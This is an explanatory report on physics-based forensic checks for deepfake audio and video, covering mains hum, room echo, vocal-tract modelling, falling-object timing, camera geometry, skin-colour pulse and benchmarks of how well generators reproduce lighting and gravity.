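In 2012, prosecutors at Croydon Crown Court in London played an undercover recording of three men allegedly arranging to sell firearms. The defence argued that police had spliced it together from separate clips. According to Heaton, Alan Cooper of the Metropolitan Police matched the mains hum in the recording to National Grid readings from the time of the alleged deal, and used the hum's continuity to show that the recording was a single clip. The jury convicted all three men.

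Heaton could find no other practical use of the method, but The Register's *Met lab claims 'biggest breakthrough since Watergate'* (2010) describes an earlier murder trial. Defence lawyers suggested that a witness had faked a voice recording, and hum analysis helped prosecutors show that it was authentic. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Dating Recordings by Power Line Fluctuations*, the police laboratory could do this because it kept its own log, with a reading every second and a half.

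Both trials involved an accusation that someone had edited or fabricated a recording by conventional means. A speech generator produces a sentence in one piece, so there is no join to find. *SpeechVerifier* (2025), which proposes a watermark for speech, treats breaks in the mains hum as evidence of tampering but describes such cues as less effective against deepfake audio.

### What missing hum does and does not show

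Missing mains hum is only weak evidence that speech is synthetic. A speech generator does not measure a live power grid, so its output may lack hum, but a genuine recording may also lack it because someone made it outdoors, walked around with the phone or sent it through an app that filters out low sounds. In Wyton and Rehman's test, 62% of genuine recordings had no usable hum. Even if all synthetic speech also had none, missing hum would multiply the odds of fabrication by only 1 ÷ 0.62, or 1.6.

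A matching program returns a best match even when there is no hum, so the examiner first has to confirm that each window has a pronounced peak and that the frequency changes slowly.

A clear hum that does not match the log for the claimed time is much stronger evidence, but it does not show that the speech is synthetic. The recording may be genuine but have a false date, or the building may have been using its own generator. An examiner also needs a log for the right grid. Wyton and Rehman note that Britain and continental Europe have public records, that access to American records is restricted, and that China does not publish any.

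Matching hum also doesn't prove that the voice is real. If someone plays a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker and records it in an ordinary room, the new recording contains the real hum of that room. The hum matches the time of the re-recording, so the file will pass the check if its caption claims that time. Someone could also mix a fake voice with a genuine background recording. Wyton and Rehman exclude forgers who add hum from the correct grid and time.

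### Hum in video

Mains-powered lights can flicker at twice the grid's frequency, 100 or 120 times a second. Most phone cameras read each frame row by row, so some rows are slightly brighter than others, and a program can recover the flicker from these faint bands. In suitable clips from one dataset, the recovered signal had an average correlation of 0.98 with a simultaneous recording of the power supply.

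Generated video contains what looks like the same flicker. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) examined 1,072 real and generated clips. In the 804 with a measurable signal near 100 or 120 Hz, the signal's strength distinguished real from generated video no better than guessing (AUC 0.509).

Small changes in brightness from one frame to the next produce signals at every multiple of the frame rate. At 25 frames a second, the fourth multiple is 100 Hz, so the clip seems to come from a 50 Hz grid. The fifth multiple of 24 and the fourth multiple of 30 are both 120 Hz, which suggests a 60 Hz grid. All 100 clips from StepVideo, which generates 25 frames a second, read as 50 Hz. At least 95% of the clips from each of four generators running at 24 or 30 frames a second, including Sora and Veo 3, read as 60 Hz.

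This can also mislead an examiner about genuine footage. A daytime video shot in London at 30 frames a second might seem to come from a 60 Hz country. Wyton and Rehman recommend reporting the frame rate with each reading, or withholding the reading at frame rates that cause the problem.

Comparing the drift with a grid log avoids this mistake, as does comparing the flicker with the hum on the video's own soundtrack. For one real scene, the flicker and the hum had a correlation of 0.80. Wyton and Rehman also tested two AI recreations of that scene, which should have been on a 50 Hz grid, and found flicker at 60 Hz. They take this as evidence that the recreations carry no live grid signal, but the frame rate alone would explain the result if these clips ran at 24 or 30 frames a second.

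Even when they work well, checks of hum and flicker cannot expose a face swap, because the original footage keeps its real hum and flicker. Wyton and Rehman combined their hum checks with detectors for altered faces and mismatched lips, and tested the system on 90 clips, 40 of them from a face-swap dataset. It was right 48% to 52% of the time, depending on how they combined the parts.

### Reverberation time

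When someone stops talking in a room, the sound keeps reflecting off the walls as it dies away. The reverberation time is how long it takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its original energy. Sabine's formula gives a rough estimate:

T = 0.161 V ÷ A

V is the room's volume in cubic metres. A is its absorbing area in square metres, found by multiplying each surface's area by the share of sound it absorbs and adding the results. A furnished living room of 50 cubic metres with an absorbing area of 16 square metres has a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds. For a church of 5,000 cubic metres with an absorbing area of 250 square metres, the time is 3.2 seconds.

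A program can estimate a room's reverberation time from speech by finding words that end abruptly and measuring how quickly the sound fades. Background noise usually drowns out the end of the decay, so the program measures an early part and extrapolates. If the sound falls by 20 decibels in 0.17 seconds, it would take about 0.5 seconds to fall by 60, the drop that defines reverberation time. Many words fade gradually even without an echo, so the steepest falls give the best estimate.

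An examiner can compare the echo in a recording with the room shown in the video. A speech supposedly given in a bare stone church should not have the echo of a living room. The examiner can also check whether the echo changes within the recording. If the reverberation time drops from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds for three words in the middle of a sentence, someone may have inserted those words. *Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Using Environmental Signature* (2014) uses changes in the acoustic traces of the surroundings to locate splices.

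Both tests can flag genuine recordings. A microphone clipped to a speaker's collar picks up little echo, even in a church. Noise suppression in phones and video calls removes some of the echo and may remove more from one word than the next. The amount of echo also changes when a speaker turns away from the microphone or walks into a corridor.

### Echo and the speaker's distance

*Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the sound with the speaker's visible distance from the camera. When a speaker's distance from the microphone doubles, the direct sound of the voice weakens by 6 decibels, but the late echo stays roughly the same. Speech should therefore become less clear as the speaker moves away. One measure of clarity is C50, the ratio in decibels of the sound arriving in the first 50 milliseconds to the sound arriving later.

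The program separates speech from background noise, then calculates C50 and the ratio of speech to noise in 300-millisecond windows. It uses the picture to estimate distance, groups the windows by distance, and measures how much the sound varies within each group. A small neural network uses these statistics to classify the video as real or fake.

On 40 videos of people moving as they spoke, the method's AUC was 0.745, compared with 0.510 and 0.552 for two detectors that check whether lips match speech. If half the videos were fake, the 95% confidence interval for 0.745 would be about 0.59 to 0.90. The AUC was 0.733 on a broader set of 180 videos and 0.651 on a separate set, mostly of people who stayed still. Averaging the method's scores with those of a lip-reading detector raised the AUC on the broader set to as much as 0.780.

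The echo measure, C50, contributed most, and removing it lowered the AUC on the broader set to 0.616. However, the network does not directly test whether clarity falls with distance. It also relies on synthetic speech tending to vary less than real speech, which is a property of the generators and not a law of acoustics. The physical argument also assumes that the microphone is on the camera. If a presenter wears a microphone and walks away from the camera, they look farther away but the distance from mouth to microphone stays the same.

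A forger can give a synthetic voice a suitable echo. *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection* (2024) shows that speech detectors become less reliable when fake speech has room echo, and that training them on such speech helps. If the forger applies a single echo to the whole recording, a splice test would also find no change in the echo. Replaying a clean synthetic voice in a real room has the same effect, and the echo fits that room because the room produced it.

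### Reconstructing the vocal tract

The throat and mouth act like a tube whose changing width strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. In *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?* (USENIX Security 2022), Blue, Warren and colleagues work backwards from the sound to the shape of the tube. They expected synthetic speech to require shapes that human anatomy does not allow.

Their model divides the vocal tract into 15 short tubes, each about 1.07 centimetres long. Where two tubes meet, part of the sound wave reflects back. The strength of the reflection depends on their cross-sectional areas:

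r = (A₂ − A₁) ÷ (A₂ + A₁)

A₁ is the area of the tube nearer the vocal cords and A₂ is that of the next tube. If A₁ is 3.7 square centimetres and r is −0.5, A₂ is 1.23 square centimetres. The program starts with a tube of constant width and adjusts the reflections until the model produces the same balance of frequencies as the recording. It then calculates the areas one after another, starting from an assumed area at the vocal cords, so an error near the start affects every later tube.

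The sounds on either side of a vowel affect how people pronounce it, so Blue and colleagues analysed pairs of neighbouring sounds. For each useful pair, they chose a threshold for the area of the vocal tract at one point. In the word "out", for example, an area below about 2.1 square centimetres counted as a sign of a fake. A recording failed if most of its measurements fell on the wrong side of their thresholds.

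The researchers used recordings of 300 American speakers and cloned each voice from about 30 seconds of speech with Real-Time Voice Cloning, a free program. They chose the thresholds using 51 speakers and tested them on the other 249. For the sound "doh", the fake voices seemed to come from a vocal tract about the size and shape of a drinking straw. More than 350 pairs of sounds showed similar faults.

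Blue and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.5%, a false alarm rate of 2.5% and a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 99.9% when all of a speaker's sentences are joined together. These figures are inconsistent, because the test had almost equal amounts of real and fake speech, so the first two imply a precision of about 97.5%. The detection rate from a single sentence was 92.4%.

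With its original thresholds, Blue and colleagues' method did not detect nine samples of Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's voices from another generator, the commercial system Lyrebird. It caught all nine after they chose new thresholds using Lyrebird's samples, but they had no separate samples for a fair test. The real speeches also came from State of the Union addresses, so differences in microphones and rooms may have helped the method tell real from fake. Thresholds based purely on anatomy would not have to change for each generator.

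The tube model is anatomically correct only for vowels, which make up about 38% of the sounds in English. It also depends on an automatic transcript to locate each sound. Loudspeaker playback, poor microphones and phone lines all change the balance of frequencies in speech. Any of these could hide a fake or make a genuine voice seem to come from a vocal tract no human could have.

Blue and colleagues also considered a forger who trains a generator to pass the test. They estimated that this would lengthen training from under 6 days to about 130 days on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. Faster hardware would shorten both times, so the extra training would do little to stop a well-equipped forger.

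### Newer synthetic speech

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) still describes detection based on how people produce speech sounds as relatively underexplored. One problem is that the tube model works best on vowels, which generators now generally model well, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same paper reports that generators can get the resonances of the vocal tract wrong. In a real throat, soft tissue and friction absorb energy, which spreads each of the lower resonances over about 40 to 200 Hz. Synthetic resonances can be unnaturally narrow. Blue and colleagues' model leaves out this absorption, so it cannot be used to test for the error directly.

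Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, tested 36 measures of breathing, voice and timing on more than 82,000 English recordings from several recent datasets. Their best equal error rate was 21.4%, meaning that the detector, when set to make both kinds of error equally often, missed 21.4% of fakes and wrongly flagged 21.4% of genuine recordings. Guessing gives 50%. On a dataset left out of training, the better of their two classifiers had an equal error rate of 32.8%.

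Some of the measures may reflect differences between the datasets rather than human physiology. Of two closely related measures of how much the voice's loudness wavers, one pointed towards real speech and the other towards fake. The method also needs at least 14 seconds of speech, which excludes many short clips.

An extra sensor can provide evidence that a sound recording lacks. *VoxAnchor* (2026) uses radar to measure vibrations of the speaker's throat. The throat carries mainly the low-frequency vibrations of the voice, while a loudspeaker vibrates with the whole sound, including the high frequencies that the mouth adds. The system accepted more than 97% of genuine speakers, under 5% of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech from an OpenAI generator played through a loudspeaker. The radar has to measure the person as they speak, so the system cannot check existing recordings.

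## Experiments on video: falling objects, camera motion and pulse

Each frame of a video must follow the same geometric rules as a single photograph, and because the frames show the same scene a fraction of a second apart, they must also be consistent with one another. A car must keep its shape as it turns, a dropped cup must speed up at the right rate, and the walls of a room must shift across the picture as they would if filmed by one moving camera. In a close-up, a speaker's skin also changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat.

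### Timing a fall

Gravity accelerates a falling object by about 9.8 metres per second every second (g). Starting from rest, the object falls a distance of

s = ½ g t²

in t seconds, which is 4.9 metres in the first second and 1.2 metres in the first half-second. To measure the acceleration in a video, an examiner needs an object of known size, which gives the scale, and the frame rate, which gives the time.

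Suppose a falling basketball, 24 centimetres across, is 48 pixels wide in the picture, so a metre is 200 pixels. The clip runs at 30 frames a second, and the examiner marks the ball's position in every third frame.

| Seconds after release | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fallen, in pixels | 0 | 10 | 39 | 88 | 157 | 245 |
| Distance since the last mark | | 10 | 29 | 49 | 69 | 88 |
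| Increase in that distance | | | 19 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The last row averages 19.5 pixels, or 0.0975 metres. Dividing by the square of the interval (0.1 × 0.1) gives 9.75 metres per second squared, so the fall passes the check. The method also works for a thrown ball, because its starting speed adds the same distance to every interval, which cancels out in the last row.

Misplacing one mark by a pixel changes one entry in the last row by 2 pixels, which shifts the calculated acceleration by 1 metre per second squared. If the examiner marked every frame, the same error would shift it by 9. It is safer to space the marks out or fit a curve through all of them.

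An error in the scale changes the measured acceleration in proportion. If the ball is really a 12-centimetre toy, the examiner will measure 19.6 metres per second squared and may flag a genuine clip. Slow motion has a larger effect because the calculation divides by time squared. At half speed the measured acceleration falls to a quarter, about 2.5, and for phone footage shot at 240 frames a second and played at 30 it falls to 0.15.

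If the phone drops one frame a third of a second into the fall, the ball jumps 44 pixels at once instead of moving 21 and then 23. The acceleration measured from frame to frame rises to 113 m/s² and then falls to −83 m/s². Everything else moving in the picture jumps at the same moment, so the examiner can tell a lost frame from a badly faked ball. Air resistance also affects the acceleration, though much more for a balloon than for a basketball.

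A clip with two falling objects needs neither a scale nor a frame rate. Their fall times and heights must satisfy

t₁² ÷ t₂² = h₁ ÷ h₂

A ball that falls from 2.25 times the height of another must take 1.5 times as long, for example 30 frames instead of 20. If the video is slowed to half speed, the counts become 60 and 40, but the ratio stays the same. For this check to work, the two objects have to be equally far from the camera, and the clip has to show both releases.

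### How objects fall in generated video

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six generators an opening frame of a ball at a known height, between 0.5 and 4 metres, and timed the impact in 75 scenes. The average acceleration ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 metres per second squared across the generators, compared with 9.8 on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon.

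The clips might have been in slow motion, so the team sped up each generator's output by a single factor. This brought the average for Google's Veo 3 to 9.4, but individual clips still ranged from 1.3 to 29.1. In scenes with two balls, Veo 3's higher ball took on average about seven frames longer than the lower one to fall the same distance, a difference that changing the playback speed cannot remove.

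Part of the low acceleration may come from balls that hover before they fall. Thozhiyoor and colleagues calculate acceleration from the height and the time of impact, and they describe no step for finding the moment of release. A real 1-metre drop takes 0.45 seconds. If the ball first hovers for half a second, the total of 0.95 seconds implies an acceleration of 2.2 m/s².

Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, did mark the release separately. They filmed 62 real drops and asked six generators to continue them from the moment of release. The object typically hung in the air for 0.94 seconds in Veo 3.1's clips and 1.73 seconds in Runway Gen-4.5's. The fall then took a median of 0.21 and 0.25 seconds respectively, close to the 0.20 seconds in the real recordings.

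The individual falls were still inaccurate. Only 27% of Veo's falls and 30% of Runway's lasted the right time for their height, to within one frame. The fitted accelerations averaged 4.5 for Veo and 5.4 for Runway, with standard deviations slightly larger than the averages. These measurements cover only generated clips, so they don't provide a false alarm rate. Such short falls are also hard to time. At 24 frames a second, a one-frame error in a 0.20-second fall changes the implied acceleration from 9.8 to either 6.7 or 15.7.

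Developers can partly correct this flaw through training. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for the generator Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips of a falling ball, which took about six hours on two data-centre processors. The average acceleration rose from 1.8 to 6.4, and the average timing gap between two balls shrank from 4.2 frames to about one. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes rewarding a generator during training for constant acceleration in falls, throws and motion on ramps. *K2V* (2026), which also aims at more plausible motion, acknowledges that such research could make generated content harder to detect.

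### Detectors that use motion

Few clips contain a clean fall, so researchers have built detectors that use any kind of movement. The simplest is D3, from Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *D3*. It needs no training on fakes and works in four steps:

1. It samples up to two seconds of video at 8 frames a second, and an existing image model turns each frame into a list of numbers that summarises its content.
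2. It calculates the distance between each list and the next, which measures how much the picture changed.
3. It subtracts each distance from the following one. These second-order differences are a rough counterpart of acceleration.
4. It measures how widely the differences vary. Low variation counts as a sign of a generated video.

If the distances are 5, 8, 4 and 9, the differences are +3, −4 and +5. A smoother clip with distances of 5, 6, 6 and 5 has differences of +1, 0 and −1, and D3 would score it as more suspect.

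Zheng and colleagues tested D3 on 40 sets of generated videos from four collections. They measured average precision, a ranking score on which 100% is perfect. D3 scored 98.5% on GenVideo, 98.9% on EvalCrafter, 99.2% on VideoPhy and 88.5% on VidProM. It scored 99.9% on clips from OpenAI's Sora. Strong JPEG compression of the frames lowered the GenVideo score only to 94.5%, and heavy blurring lowered it only to 92.7%. D3 processes 1,000 clips in under a minute.

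Zheng and colleagues derive the method from Newtonian mechanics, but mechanics doesn't require a real video to be jerky. A real tripod shot of a calm lake would vary very little. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that second-order differences appear in both the background and the moving subject in real videos, but concentrate on the subject in generated ones. Camera shake would produce the pattern in real videos, and a generator could learn to imitate it.

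Some of D3's success on GenVideo also came from how the test prepared its real clips. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (Ben Hayun and colleagues, 2026) found that the real videos ran at only 3 frames a second and that D3's code repeated frames to reach 8. A repeated frame has a distance of zero from the one before, so the distances in the real clips alternated between zero and large values. The generated clips had no repeated frames.

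*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) measured the effect of frame rate on D3, using 520 clips from ten commercial generators and 1,000 real clips. D3's AUC was 0.845 with the real clips at their full 24 frames a second. Cutting the same real clips to 3 frames a second and repeating frames to fill the gaps raised the AUC to 0.988. Varying the strength of the video compression changed the AUC by no more than 0.001.

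A more elaborate detector borrows its physics from fluids. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection*, treat the probability of each possible frame as a fluid that flows over time without appearing or vanishing. Their statistic is

NSG = S ÷ (λ − C)

S describes how to change each pixel to make the frame more typical of the images a pre-trained diffusion model has learned. C is the rate at which the frame's log-probability changes with time, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The detector compares these values with those of a reference set of real videos and flags clips that differ too much.

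Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on 10,000 real clips and 10,000 from the generator Pika, then tested it on ten other generators from GenVideo. Its average AUC was 0.961, and it caught 88% of generated clips overall and 79% of Sora's. The reported accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 5%. When they trained it with clips from another generator, SEINE, in place of Pika's, it caught 97% of generated clips, but the implied false alarm rate rose to 25%.

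They point out that their conservation equation holds for any probability that changes over time. It therefore holds for generated videos too, and a high score shows only that a clip differs from the reference videos. Motion also contributed less than the name suggests, since the part of the statistic that describes change over time had an AUC of 0.790 by itself, compared with 0.919 for the part that describes single frames.

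A detector can score well on a test collection by recognising where the real clips came from. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from their neighbours. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) reports that counting these frame types separates real from generated clips in one collection with an AUC of 0.999, without using the picture. Four detectors in that study, each set to flag 5% of the real clips in its own collection, flagged 15% or more of the real clips in another.

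*MotionPhys* (2026) reduces one such risk by training its detector, which analyses the paths of moving points, on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, and testing it on videos from others. Its results are competitive on most of these other generators.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Reality Perception Gap*. They collected 10,000 clips, 70% of them generated or altered with recent models such as Wan 2.2 and LTX-2, and compressed each one between one and 20 times with settings measured from six social platforms. They also changed the speed of 40% of the clips and cropped 30%. D3 had the best AUC of the 18 detectors, at only 0.693. At its usual threshold it caught 74% of fakes and wrongly flagged 44% of genuine clips, so a flag raised the odds that a clip was fake by a factor of about 1.7. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, it caught 1.3% of fakes, hardly more than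 the 1% that random flagging would catch.

Compression is probably not the main reason for D3's decline, given TokenRhythm's result. Liu and colleagues found that new generators and unfamiliar content weaken detectors before any compression. Repeated compression did far more damage to WaveRep, a statistical detector that relies on fine pixel patterns. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to near 0.5 within five rounds.

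### One scene, one camera

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones. For a sideways movement b and a focal length of f pixels, a fixed point at depth Z shifts by

f b ÷ Z

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimetre camera movement shifts a chair 2 metres away by 50 pixels and a window 10 metres away by 10 pixels. If the camera moves 20 centimetres, the chair must shift by 100 pixels and the window by 20. If the window shifts by 30 pixels instead, its calculated distance is 6.7 metres rather than the 10 metres calculated from the first movement, so either the window moved or the frames do not show one rigid scene.

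Structure from motion, a standard technique for building 3D models from photographs, extends this test to any camera movement. A program finds distinctive points, matches them between frames and searches for the 3D positions and camera movements that best explain all the matches. Each sighting of a point gives two measurements, so one hundred points in ten frames give 2,000. The program solves for only 360 unknowns: three coordinates for each point and six numbers for the camera's position and orientation in each frame. Because the measurements far outnumber the unknowns, errors in the scene show up as gaps between a point's observed and predicted positions. The true scale doesn't matter, because a scene and a camera path twice as large would produce the same video.

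*Illusion or Integrity?* (2026) lists typical failures in generated video: backgrounds that slide independently of the camera, surfaces that stretch like rubber, and sizes and depths that could not occur together in one scene. In *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation*, Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate the camera's movement separately from different parts of the picture. The results should agree if the scene is rigid. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) counts how many correct matches between frames remain as the gap between them grows, which exposes scenes that slowly change shape.

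A single score for a whole clip gives an examiner little to check. *NRG-Twins* (2026) provides 871 generated clips in which each pixel is labelled with how far, in degrees, its content departs from a rigid scene. A detector trained on these clips maps such departures in a new video, so an examiner can look at the marked region and see whether, for example, a wall bends.

Genuine footage breaks the assumptions too. People, water and leaves move by themselves, so the program has to exclude them. Phone cameras read out each frame row by row, so upright lines slant when the camera pans quickly, and stabilisation software warps frames to hide shake. A camera on a tripod doesn't change viewpoint, so there is no depth to test. Researchers designed most of these measures to grade generators or to prepare clips for 3D modelling. Before examiners can use them as forensic checks, someone has to measure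 how often ordinary phone video fails them.

### Reading a pulse from skin colour

Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it. With each heartbeat the amount of blood in the skin rises, and the skin reflects slightly less light. The change is too small to see, but averaging thousands of pixels can reveal it. Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, extract the heart rate as follows:

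1. A program tracks points on the face and warps every frame to the same position, so that head movements do not look like colour changes.
2. It averages the skin colour in each frame and combines the red, green and blue values in a way that reduces the effect of changing light.
3. It keeps only variations between 0.7 and 3 cycles a second, or 42 to 180 beats a minute.
4. It calculates the strength of each frequency in 10-second windows and subtracts the same measurement from the background, which removes flicker that affects the whole picture.
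5. It follows the strongest remaining frequency over time. A peak at 1.2 cycles a second means 72 beats a minute.

A June 2026 New York Times article, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), described Farid's use of the same signal. He could sometimes see a real person's heartbeat in the colour of their skin, "whereas an A.I. avatar was flatlined".

Seibold and colleagues had found heartbeats in deepfakes a year earlier. They filmed 12 people, some of them wearing heart monitors, and made 858 face-swap videos from the recordings, replacing each person's face but keeping their expressions and head movements. Pulse readings from these videos differed from the original person's measured heart rate by an average of 1.85 beats a minute, compared with 1.80 for the genuine videos. For another 32 swaps made with DeepFaceLive, a program that works in real time, the average difference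 was 3.24.

Both observations can be correct because the fakes are made differently. A face-swap program processes a real video frame by frame, and the small colour changes in the filmed person's skin can pass through to the new face. When a generator animates an avatar from a photograph and a soundtrack, there is no real footage from which a pulse could carry over, as *PulseGuard* (2026) points out for seven such programs.

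The distinction matters for live video calls. In the lecture described in the same article, Farid discussed North Korean operatives who impersonate American job applicants on Zoom. If an impostor uses a real-time face swap, the examiner may detect the impostor's own heartbeat and take it as a sign that the face is real.

### What pulse detectors respond to

A detector can separate real people from avatars without measuring a pulse. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) compares a simple measure of colour change with RhythmFormer, a network designed to extract heartbeats. It takes the colour measure from both the face and the background, where there is no blood. The table gives the AUC for each.

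| Type of fake | Colour change, face | Colour change, background | RhythmFormer, face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still photograph animated from sound | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.869 |
| Still photograph animated from another person's movements | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.701 |
| Face swap in real footage | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.509 |
| Older face edits (FaceForensics++) | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.549 |

For animated photographs, colour changes in the background exposed fakes as well as those in the face did, and the most useful changes were faster than any heartbeat. Adding an artificial pulse to avatars made only 2.5% of them pass as real, while adding rapid flicker to genuine clips made 99.8% of them look fake. The flicker seems to arise when a generator builds a sequence from one still picture. Like the false mains flicker in generated video, it resembles a physical signal but comes from the way the frames are made.

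RhythmFormer responds partly to heart-rate frequencies. Its near-random score on face swaps fits Seibold and colleagues' finding that swaps inherit a pulse, but compression could also have removed the pulse from both real and fake clips. Harraq and Aldwairi note that without heart monitors they can show only that the detectors do not mainly depend on a pulse, not that every avatar lacks one.

Heavy recompression lowered the AUC for sound-driven avatars from 0.998 to 0.857, and retraining on compressed clips brought it back up to 0.931. Detection was far less reliable on video from a new source. A detector trained on these avatars and the matching real clips flagged 99.1% of the genuine videos in FaceForensics++ as fake.

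*Aletheia* (Ghori, 2026) combines pulse measurements with optical flow and reflections in one network and reports an AUC of 0.992 on FaceForensics++ and 0.981 on Celeb-DF v2. Harraq and Aldwairi's background test would help show whether the pulse measurements contribute to those scores.

Seibold and colleagues suggest examining how blood moves through different parts of the face, since a swap may carry over the driver's heart rate but distort this pattern. A first detector based on maps of this blood flow had an AUC of 0.874 on part of their own dataset, which they filmed in a studio under steady white light. Conditions in news footage are less favourable. *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates* reports that several methods of reading a pulse from video are less accurate above 80 beats a minute, and a frightened witness's heart rate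 could easily be higher than that.

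## Benchmarks: are generators learning the physics?

In 2024 Sarkar and colleagues suspected that correct geometry would need a new kind of generator, while Farid thought that larger models might be enough. Detector scores cannot settle this question, because a detector may succeed by recognising other patterns in a generator's output rather than its physical errors. A benchmark tests the generator directly by setting a task with a known physical answer, such as the direction of the light in a room, and measuring how far the output is from that answer.

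### Painting a ball into a real room

In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) measured how well 16 image models from the past four years match the light in a real photograph. They tested open models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and commercial ones, such as Google's Nano Banana 2 and Adobe's Firefly 5. The results date from September 2026.

The test uses an existing collection of indoor photographs. A flash lit each room from 25 directions in turn, and each photograph contains a real grey ball and a chrome one. After removing overexposed and noisy photographs, the team had 23,023 left, covering 1,006 scenes. They covered both balls with flat grey discs so that models could not copy them, then asked each model to replace the discs with two matte grey spheres, shaded to match the light in the room.

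A program then finds the painted ball and discards it unless it is round, complete and shaded. It renders another ball under a trial light and adjusts the light and the material until the two balls match. The error is the angle between the trial light's final direction and the true light direction, which the team calculated from the bright spot on the real ball.

FLUX.1 Fill, an open model from November 2024, had the lowest median error, at 11.4 degrees, followed by Z-Image Turbo at 11.9. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the highest, at 34.8 degrees, while Hunyuan 2.1 had 28.2 and HiDream 24.8. Newer models were no better than older ones, and size made no clear difference. The error was 15.8 degrees for a version of FLUX.2 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 15.7 for one with 9 billion.

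Part of each error comes from the measurement. When Giroux and colleagues ran the same program on photographs of the real balls, its median error was 9.35 degrees, which they treat as an upper limit. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the best model's own error would be at least about 6.5 degrees. An examiner comparing the shading on two people would rarely notice a mismatch that small, since estimates from genuine flash photographs can easily be off by 8 degrees. Sharp cast shadows allow a finer test. Kee and colleagues used them to expose an inserted sphere when the light differed by only 3.6 degrees. The benchmark did not measure the painted balls' shadows.

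The errors depend on where the light comes from. Excluding the three worst models, the typical error was about 12 degrees for light from the front or from above, 20 to 23 degrees for light from the side, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. The models tend to render objects as if the light were closer to the camera's direction than it is. On the typical fitted line, light from 45 degrees to one side produces a ball that looks lit from about 25 degrees. An inserted object is therefore easier to expose in a side-lit or backlit scene.

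The models do more than match the colours around the ball. A nearby flash strikes two balls from slightly different directions, and 12 of the 16 models reproduced this difference to within a median of 5 degrees. Every model's median colour difference was below 6 on a standard scale where people start to notice a mismatch at about 3 and see two distinct colours at 6. Comparing the brightness patterns on the painted and real balls, which requires no fitted light, ranked the models in much the same order as the angles did.

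All the scenes were indoors with one dominant light, and none had light from directly behind the subject, so the results may not apply to sunlight or to rooms with several lamps. The models that painted the fewest usable balls also tended to have the largest errors on the ones kept. All the models had a real photograph to copy the light from, so the test did not measure whether they keep the light consistent across a scene they have invented, which matters more for wholly generated images.

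### What generators treat as unnatural

Another test gives a model a picture with impossible lighting and measures how accurately it predicts random noise added to the picture. Most current image generators learn by making this kind of prediction, and they do it less accurately on pictures unlike those they learned from. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) used this prediction error to test 25 open image and video generators in October 2026.

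A busy picture raises the prediction error whether or not its physics is correct, so Fukiage compared two versions of the same rendered scene. To test shadows and reflections, he mirrored the floor, which left the objects in place but swapped their shadows or reflections. To test light direction, he mirrored the central object, so its bright side no longer matched those of its neighbours. He made 96 pairs of each kind, and 105 people rated how natural each picture looked on a scale of 1 to 5.

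The prediction error generally rose where people saw something wrong. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the rise in a model's error and the drop in people's ratings had a median of 0.33 and reached 0.64 for Wan2.1 14B, a video model. A wrong shadow under a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way the shadow should point, raised the error and lowered the ratings. Wrong shadows under shapes without such landmarks had little effect on either. Reflections of the wrong colour lowered the ratings sharply but raised the error only slightly. Deleting shadows could even lower the error.

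A model that had learned the rule of the light point would register every misplaced shadow, whatever the shape of the object. Fukiage concludes that the models instead rely on statistical cues much like those that people use. Larger models were generally more sensitive to the altered lighting, though, and for reflections their sensitivity kept growing even though their responses came no closer to human ratings. This matters for forensics because, to pass a physical check, a forger's generator would have to avoid errors that people overlook.

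The study is limited because its scenes were simple and rendered, and because outsiders cannot access the commercial generators' prediction errors. A model may also detect a wrong shadow and still fail to draw a correct one.

### Falling balls, a year on

Thozhiyoor and colleagues' December 2025 study of slow falls, described earlier, also tested whether larger models or more detailed prompts would help. The larger versions of two generators had slightly lower median accelerations than the smaller ones, at 1.19 against 1.24 metres per second squared for Wan and 1.01 against 1.30 for Cosmos. Stating the height of the drop, the size of the ball and the position of the camera in the prompt did not help either, and Veo 3's average fell from 2.3 to 1.6. The researchers suspect that slow-motion footage in the training data and training that rewards attractive pictures are partly to blame.

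*GAUGE* (2026) measures the fall of a 6-centimetre ball before its first bounce. It scores the form of the fall and its acceleration separately, because a ball can trace a smooth curve and still accelerate at the wrong rate. None of the generators it tested in August 2026 got both right.

| Generator | Date of study | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | December 2025 | 2.3 | Thozhiyoor and colleagues |
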